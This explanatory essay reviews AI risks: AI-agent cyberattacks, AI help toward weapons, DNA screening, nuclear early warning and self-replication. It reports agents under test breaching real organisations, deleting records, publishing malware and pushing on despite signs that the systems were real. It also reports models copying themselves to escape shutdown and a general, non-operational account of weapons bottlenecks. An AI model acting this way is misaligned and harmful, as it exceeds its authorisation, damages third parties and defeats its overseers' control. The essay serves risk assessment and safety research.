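Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching the alerts. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also switched off one of the stronger Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation. A set-up error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without a login. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and used no cloud services. The test was probably harder than real life in some ways, because the simulated company had no careless employees or forgotten old servers.

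AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a claim about the models' skill, since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human adviser might improve it. But the models might succeed less often against a company whose security staff work through the night. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

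Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Few attackers can run these models without safeguards today, but according to Help Net Security, he expects open-weight models with similar abilities in 2027.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which attackers used its own model to carry out most of the operation. The company said it was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a small number of them.

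According to Anthropic, the AI examined the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from exploration to active attack and the choice of what to steal. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. The AI also produced false results, listing passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its output.

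Outside specialists doubted parts of this account. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as internet addresses and malware samples, that defenders normally use to look for the same attackers in their own networks. Critics also pointed out that the group relied on common hacking tools and that an AI company gains attention from stories about how powerful its models are. Anthropic had to correct its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second, because the rate was often only several per second.

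The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is also hard to interpret, because an agent that makes a thousand attempts to break in accounts for nearly all the actions. The people did a much larger share of the work if we count the decisions that determined whether the campaign succeeded.

### Attack agents in ordinary use

ARTEX, a program released in July 2026 for authorised penetration testing, lets an operator set a goal and leaves AI agents to plan and carry out the steps. Shivam reports in *ARTEX explained* that the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, healthcare providers and others. Microsoft found that groups linked to China and North Korea had also adopted it.

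Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes two of the cases that Microsoft studied. In one, a group aligned with China went from choosing its target to holding privileged access in less than three hours, causing more than 151,000 failed sign-ins. In the other, an agent went from searching for exposed passwords to taking data in five minutes. Guessing passwords in bulk is an old technique that doesn't need AI. An agent saves time after a guess succeeds, because it can use the password without waiting for a person to return to the keyboard.

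Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ARTEX has allowed criminals with few resources to run complex attacks. For now, its speed makes it easier to detect, because it sends bursts of varied requests faster than any person could sustain and by default does nothing to hide them. The NCSC says such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that later ones may be stealthier.

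The victims include governments. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) describes an attack that the Commission first detected on 22 October and that reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. Canada found a breach in an online system for export permits on 25 November. *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools had enabled an attack on the welfare and pensions department. Canada did not name its attackers or link its breach to the other two.

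According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may have occurred because investigators had just learned to identify ARTEX in logs. Even so, Microsoft, the FBI and several governments have now described attacks in which people set the goals and AI agents did much of the technical work. These accounts make the main claim about the 2025 campaign more credible, but they do not confirm any of the details that critics questioned.

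### When models under test attacked real organisations

AI agents have also broken into organisations that nobody meant to attack. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

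METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities of AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* similarly reports that one agent entered an outside system because the system held information about the project behind the test. The agents could attack Hugging Face without any hostility towards it, because its data looked useful for their task.

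The news led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, which it did not name. According to Axios, two of the organisations had not noticed. The models had been working on exercises that required them to find hidden information on a fictional target, and had been wrongly told that they had no internet access.

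Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of an exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model then used stolen login details to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the system was not part of its exercise. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

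Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. It first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had described the real internet as a simulation and appeared to believe it. Its researchers then reran parts of the records with altered evidence and concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when given clearer signs that the systems were real, until the evidence became unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

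In a simulation based on these incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic cautions that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. It also stresses that each run involved a single copy of a model, that no model tried to hide what it had done, and that the normal safeguards were off. These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, but it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

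Both sets of incidents are evidence about what models tend to do as well as what they can do. Testers had told these models to hack something, so the incidents provide little evidence about how a model would behave when helping someone with a spreadsheet. But they show that a model can cause real damage while pursuing a goal that its developer approved.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

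OpenAI classifies its models under the Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The High level requires strong safeguards before release, and the Critical level requires them during development as well. Requiring them during development makes sense after a summer in which models did damage while their developers were still testing them.

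In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first Critical model. Under OpenAI's definition, this meant that Astra without safeguards could do at least one of the two things that make a model Critical. The version it then released refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities.

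The Zero Energy test later gave this judgement some independent support. AISI gave Astra only a goal, and the model did original research to reach it on a hardened network. But the test covered one small network without defenders, and the framework doesn't specify how well protected a "hardened" target must be. OpenAI also both wrote the definitions and applied them. A Critical rating brings restrictions that cost the company money, which is a reason to take the rating seriously, but it also advertises a powerful product.

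### Human attackers who work faster

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. On this view, the main danger at present is that the spies and criminals who already break into networks can break into more of them. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit this view well. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) quotes the Canadian government as saying that many of the techniques and flaws were well known and that AI helped attackers find and use them more quickly.

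Sceptics doubt that the newest models have changed even this much. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence against gradual harm, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and criminals need time to build new tools into their work.

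The NCSC's view is better supported for now, but two findings don't fit it well. The Astra models did more than repeat known techniques quickly, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no human attacker behind them. Either behaviour could become the larger problem as models improve, but most organisations are more likely to be attacked by a person using an AI agent against a list of targets.

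AI can defeat a defence that used to work just by making attackers faster. When a software company publishes a fix, it also reveals to attackers that a flaw exists. Suppose a firm installs fixes once a week and attackers need ten days to build an exploit from each one, so the firm is always protected in time. If AI cuts the ten days to one, and fixes come out evenly through the week, then for about six in seven flaws attackers will have an exploit before the firm installs the fix.

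The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours. The same AI models can help defenders find flaws before attackers do, but somebody still has to install the fixes. A hospital laboratory may need to test an update first, in case it stops a machine that patients depend on.

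## Can AI help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons?

An AI agent can do most of the work of a cyberattack because almost everything it needs to reach is on a network. A biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, however, is a physical thing, so somebody must obtain the ingredients, process them without dying or getting caught, and release the result where people are. A model can explain, plan and design, but a lack of help with these tasks is often not what stops an attacker.

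Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, divided the work of making and using such weapons into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation (turning a material into a usable weapon) and delivery. They asked specialists how AI might affect each stage over the next five to ten years. Most expected it to speed up the work of people who already had skills and money, and to do much less for everyone else. These results are informed opinion from between 17 and 53 people per core question, and they predate the models of 2026.

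### A different obstacle for each weapon

The main bottleneck for biological weapons is practical laboratory skill. Many disease organisms occur in nature, much of the science is published, and hospitals and drug companies use the same equipment. But living things are unpredictable. A weapon maker has to keep an organism alive and dangerous while growing, storing and spreading it, and a small mistake at any point can make it harmless.

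Making chemical weapons takes skill too, but it is harder to get the precursors (the chemicals from which a weapon is made) and to produce enough of the weapon safely. The basic chemistry of the older poisons has been known for many decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, governments must declare certain precursors and let inspectors visit the plants that handle them. Even if a group obtains the precursors, its chemists can easily poison themselves during production.

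Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Software cannot produce this material, which takes years of work, a lot of money and large plants that are hard to hide.

Advice can therefore ease the bottleneck for biological weapons more than for chemical or nuclear ones, and most research on AI and these weapons concerns biology. Bajema and Zarka think this focus has gone too far. They argue that it considers what attackers could do but not what they want to do, and that it draws attention away from nuclear weapons, where governments are already bringing in AI. Few groups have ever moved from interest in biological weapons to a serious attempt, and most terrorists keep to methods they know. For example, a University of Cambridge study cited in the Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) found that Boko Haram militants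 had used several chatbots, including for work on explosive devices, a kind of weapon they already used.

### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

Some skills come only with practice, and even the people who have them cannot fully write them down. Researchers call such skills tacit knowledge. A baker can tell from the feel of the dough when to stop kneading, and an experienced biologist can often see that a dish of cells is unhealthy before any instrument confirms it.

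Even governments lose tacit knowledge. In the 2000s, the United States needed more of a material code-named Fogbank, which it had made for its warheads decades earlier. Most of the people who knew the process had retired or left, and their records were incomplete. It took years and tens of millions of dollars to learn how to make the material again.

The best-known case of this problem is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with thousands of members, a lot of money and several trained scientists. In 1993, it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. The bacteria came from a harmless strain, and the cult's equipment spread them badly.

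Aum had more success with chemical weapons. In 1994 it released the nerve gas sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 it released sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times. The Tokyo sarin was impure because the cult had made it in a hurry, and the method of release was crude. A purer batch would probably have killed many more.

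Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members in prison for a 2011 study, concluded that chemical weapons had been easier for Aum than biological ones, in large part because of tacit knowledge. But a lack of hands-on skill only partly explains the anthrax failure. Aum also used a harmless strain, an error that a knowledgeable adviser might notice, while clogged equipment and contaminated cultures are harder to fix from a distance. An AI system might therefore have corrected the choice of strain without solving the other problems. Patient troubleshooting over many months might also have fixed those, since Aum had time and nobody was stopping it.

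### Models that advise and models that design

Language models, which power chatbots, can explain a method, find relevant papers and suggest why an experiment went wrong, so they might make a beginner more capable. Biological design tools are more specialised models, trained on data such as DNA sequences or protein shapes, that propose new sequences or molecules. Using their output takes scientific training, so they mostly help experts, who might make something more harmful than anything found in nature. Bajema and Zarka call these two effects "uplift" and "raising the ceiling".

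Recent language models outscore leading virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the virologists scored 22 per cent on average, while the models scored between 55 and 61 per cent. METR (2026) reports that o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, did better than 94 per cent of the experts on questions in their own specialities.

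On the same test, biology novices who had a model's help scored only 28 per cent, far below the model's score on its own. They may have asked the wrong questions, or rejected correct advice because they could not tell it was correct.

AI design tools have produced working viruses, though not ones that infect people. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used models trained on genetic sequences to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. They made and tested roughly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, treats the result as a strong warning sign in *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

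The blogger eukaryote (2026), who has a background in bacteriophage research, is less impressed. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* compares the experiment to training a model on many copies of a famous poem, giving it the opening line and then admiring the poem it writes. The criticism is fair about originality, because the designs were variations on a virus that biologists have studied for decades. But a variation on a known virus can also be dangerous, and eukaryote would like this line of research to stop.

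Language models and design tools are also becoming harder to separate. A language-model agent can run a design tool, read its output and choose which candidates to pursue, so a person may no longer need to know how the tool works, though they would still have to make whatever it proposed.

### Forty thousand molecules on a screen

In 2022, four researchers described an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used AI to look for new drugs. Its software normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the company had it search for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, it produced about 40,000 candidates that scored above the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that the software had not seen in training, and others were new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

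The researchers made none of them. They had not set out to build a weapon, and said they were shocked by how easy the exercise was. It became the standard example of how very little extra work it can take to make a useful AI system serve the opposite purpose.

Each of the 40,000 candidates was a structure and a predicted score. The prediction might be wrong, especially for molecules unlike those in the training data. Even if it was right, a chemist would still need the precursors and a way to make the molecule safely, so the list is of little use to a group that lacks these. The product might also break down in storage or fail to spread through the air. Bajema and Zarka point out that existing chemical weapons are effective, so most attackers have little reason to invent a new one.

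New molecules cause a problem for controls that rely on lists, because a customs officer or chemical supplier cannot look up a substance that nobody has named. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solves this by prohibiting any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed, but the ban doesn't help anyone recognize a new one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

We can't tell from benchmarks and candidate lists whether AI would help an untrained person get further in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, investigated this in the summer of 2025 with a randomised controlled trial, the method medical researchers use to test drugs. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

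The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course in using AI models, but no instruction in biology, and they had to work out for themselves which supplies they needed.

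The trial's five tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The models ran without the developers' safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain the outcome. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded, but even that gap fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also completed that task about six days sooner and tended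 to get further through the procedures for the other tasks.

Because so few people finished, the researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The pooled results suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, where 1 means no difference. The data therefore fit a modest benefit best, but they are also compatible with a slight hindrance or with more than a doubling of the chance of success.

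### Why the trial settles less than it seems to

The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it could have missed a real one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. So few people in either group succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

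The trial also provides evidence against a large uplift. Its pooled estimate makes an uplift of more than about 2.6-fold unlikely for these models and these users. Before the results were known, experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish, five times the share that did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, which is far more than the 2025 trial found.

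A real attempt would also be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. The participants did not have to buy materials secretly, equip a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, get help from other people, or start with some training. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

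People also disagree about why the AI group did so poorly. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". If such bad advice was the larger problem, better models would fix it. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work conveyed things that text did not.

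Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, went back to the chat records and laboratory notebooks to find out why. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked at one task that began with a choice participants could make entirely at a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group used a combination that could work. Of these, 12 finished the task, so the success rate for the manual part was 41 per cent. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, which put the rate at 21 per cent and made poor manual skill seem to be the obstacle.

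Those 29 may have been the more careful participants, in which case the others would have done worse in the lab even with good advice. Still, the reanalysis shows that much of what looked like a lack of skill was the result of bad information. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that it is risky to rely on attackers' inexperience for protection. Their view fits the trial's finding that more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. It fits less well with the 93 per cent of that group who did not complete the core sequence. The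 need for tacit knowledge is probably a real barrier that people can gradually overcome, so we can infer little from an eight-week trial about what someone could do in two years.

### What newer models have shown so far

Nobody seems to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American AI company Reflection describes a small trial that compared how well its model Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan. Nobody carried out the plans, and the company says the results were not statistically significant. Reflection is at an early stage of laboratory trials for more capable models.

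Tests on a computer show much larger effects than tests in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, since they can ask better questions and notice bad answers. No published laboratory trial has measured how much AI helps people with some training, which is a serious gap in the evidence because they are the people most likely to succeed with a weapon.

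Models still have trouble deciding which experiment to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading models the records of real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria that described the scientists' actual decision. A model could lose marks for a sensible choice that differed from the scientists', and each model had only one attempt per task. A one-sentence hint often led the models to the right answer, so they seem to have had the knowledge without seeing that it applied.

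Automation could also remove some of the manual work. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a system called AutoDNA turns a request in ordinary language into an experiment that laboratory machines carry out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still built the laboratory, prepared the ingredients, restocked supplies and dealt with breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. The people who ran the system supplied the tacit knowledge, so the person making the request did not need it. Whoever runs such a laboratory therefore has to check what its customers request.

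All of these cases start with a person's request. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

### Why developers take precautions anyway

OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology and chemistry since July 2025. Under its framework, a High model could give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who is trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. The company said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that its model could do this, but was applying the label as a precaution because it could no longer rule the danger out. The rating rests mainly on tests of written knowledge, troubleshooting and planning, and on the judgement of outside experts.

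Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it would significantly help a team that already has experts and money make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic protects its leading models as though they had reached CB-1. In June 2026, it said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

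Much of Anthropic's evidence comes from tests in which people write plans. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report published with the model in April 2026, describes a planning exercise in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 when they had the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. The experts who had the model still made errors that would have mattered, and the graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

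Anthropic's earlier trials gave mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. It lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift, and a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence of any. In another 2025 trial, Claude Opus 4 raised scores to about 2.5 times those of the comparison group. Better models explain some of the difference between these results, but a trial with eight people could only have detected a huge effect.

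The companies' precautions are consistent with the Active Site trial, even though the trial did not find the large uplift they are preparing for. The trial estimated what novices with 2025 models would achieve on average, while the companies have to decide what to do about a newer model that may help a more capable person. Leaving out a needed safeguard could also contribute to an epidemic, which is worse than annoying some legitimate biologists with an unnecessary one that makes a model refuse to discuss their work.

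I would treat the ratings as judgements, though, not measurements. The companies apply definitions they wrote themselves, as OpenAI does with its cyber levels, and words such as "significantly" are open to interpretation. There is little difference between a model that "can significantly help well-resourced attackers" and one that "has crossed CB-2", and outsiders cannot easily check which description fits. The safeguards also apply only to models that stay on a developer's servers.

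### Screening orders for DNA

Someone still has to make whatever an AI system designs, and laboratories usually order DNA from a company. The laboratory sends a text file with the sequence it wants, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Before filling an order, the company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order, and software compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and may refuse it. Because the check applies to the product, it works the same way whether the idea came from an AI model or a textbook.

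In the United States, screening began as a voluntary practice. The government first issued guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, the White House made screening a condition of government funding for life sciences research, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace those rules, which left their future uncertain for more than a year.

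The replacement came on 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on coverage in *Science*, reports that researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to checked screening real progress.

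The American rules do not bind privately funded researchers or anyone abroad. They also do not cover benchtop machines that laboratories already own, or require manufacturers to take them back. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that some of the wording is vague and that a determined person might still get what they wanted. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that people can alter an organism without ordering new DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must enforce the policy but has received little extra money to do so.

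Congress could extend the screening requirement to every customer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the text of such a law already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to meet American standards, which could spread screening to other countries faster than a treaty would. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

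AI also makes screening harder. Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, but an AI design tool may propose one that does the same thing as a dangerous sequence and looks different. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that several screening programs missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After their makers updated them, the programs still missed about 3 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening by function would help, but predicting what a sequence does is much harder than comparing it with a list. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) wrote in early October that American companies would have to judge sequences by function from 13 October, and that the promised guidance on how to do so had not appeared.

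Gronvall regards screening as necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural epidemic. That seems right, because a screening system with gaps still stops careless attackers and makes others take more risks, but it cannot be relied on alone to keep a design from causing an outbreak.

### Nuclear weapons and the people who look for them

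A bomb design is of little use without fissile material, as Libya's nuclear weapons programme showed. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Libya bought equipment for enriching uranium from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which also supplied documents on how to build a bomb. When Libya gave up the programme in 2003, it had produced no weapons material and was far from having a weapon. It would still have lacked the material if an AI system had explained the documents perfectly.

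AI could still help a government that already has a nuclear programme. Bajema and Zarka say it could help run simulations, design components, find faults in enrichment plants and search for suppliers who might not ask questions. Countries at an early stage would probably gain more than established nuclear powers, whose designs are already good. But a model needs suitable data, and the most useful data are secret. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to make nuclear programmes more efficient without making them much cheaper or opening them to new groups.

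The same abilities are useful to inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, must review huge amounts of camera footage, satellite images, trade records and scientific papers. Software can pick out a truck at an odd hour or a company buying an unusual combination of parts. Most of these flags will be false alarms, for the same reason that most vehicles flagged over a city are civilian, but here an error usually only wastes an analyst's time or leads to an extra visit.

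A government could respond by using AI to forge paperwork or set up convincing front companies. I think inspectors still come out slightly ahead, because a forged invoice doesn't hide a building, its electricity supply or the traces of uranium that workers carry out on their clothes. But this advantage depends on the country letting inspectors in, and software can't make up for a refusal.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

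AI could make nuclear war more likely without helping anyone build a bomb. Countries with nuclear weapons use satellites and radar to detect incoming missiles, and a leader may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. Bajema and Zarka say that several of these countries are already testing or using AI to support early warning and targeting.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would hardly begin with so few. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov used knowledge that was not in the computer, and he was willing to distrust the system even though it reported high confidence.

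The base-rate problem is even worse here than in drone footage, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the chance of a surprise attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Even so, only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and test the software on simulations, which may leave out whatever causes the next strange signal.

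Supporters reply that AI could make war less likely. Software that combines data from several kinds of sensor might have recognised the reflections in 1983, and faster analysis could give a leader more time to think. Both are possible, but a military that saves two minutes may respond two minutes sooner, and AI that finds hidden submarines or mobile launchers could make the other side fear losing its weapons unless it fires first.

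Another worry is the advice language models might give in a crisis. In a 2024 simulation by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five models played the governments of rival countries. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. The simulation had no real consequences, so it is weak evidence of what a model would recommend to a general, and no government is known to be planning to let a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Still, the results are a reason to keep such models away from the people who advise on that decision.

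In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement usefully rules out an automatic launch, but it doesn't cover the software that determines what appears on the president's screen. The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, records of what each system did, and tests with human operators for any AI close to nuclear weapons. The tests could include unannounced false alarms, to measure how many operators would treat them as false, as Petrov did.

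## Can an AI copy itself onto other machines?

An AI needs only other people's computers to copy itself, not any dangerous material. Researchers have been testing whether language models can do this since at least 2023. Models have now carried out every step in a laboratory, but the researchers have always removed some of the obstacles a real attempt would meet.

### What self-replication requires

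Self-replication takes five steps. The agent has to reach another machine, gain control of it, move the model's weights and the agent software there, start inference, and get the copy to do the same again. If inference doesn't start, the transferred files sit unused on the disk. If the copy runs but cannot repeat the process, it doesn't spread any further.

Reaching a machine and taking control of it is ordinary hacking. Copying itself there and starting to run is much harder for an AI than for a conventional worm, which can be smaller than a photograph. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 122 billion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. Its file takes up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need about 13 hours to send it.

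What "copying itself" means for an AI agent depends on whether it can get its model's weights. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can copy the file of weights or download the same file from a public site. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, so an agent that uses one only exchanges text with the model and has no weights to copy. It could install a different model instead, or steal people's login details and use their accounts with AI companies to keep running. Anthropic calls an agent that uses stolen accounts this way an API-based replicator, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. Such an agent needs very little from the machine it occupies, but the AI company can stop it by closing the account.

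Most of the experiments have measured whether a model can do all this when told to, not whether it tends to try unasked.

### The Fudan experiments

On 9 December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published the first widely reported claim that AI models had copied themselves. They connected two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to software that let them operate a computer, and told them to replicate. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that over ten trials, Meta's model produced a separate, working copy in 50 per cent of cases and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. In one scenario, the model had to detect that someone was about to shut it down and copy itself before they did. In another, it had to make a copy that would make further copies.

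The same group published a larger study in March 2025, in which 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves. According to Air and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model in that study succeeded in 70 per cent of trials.

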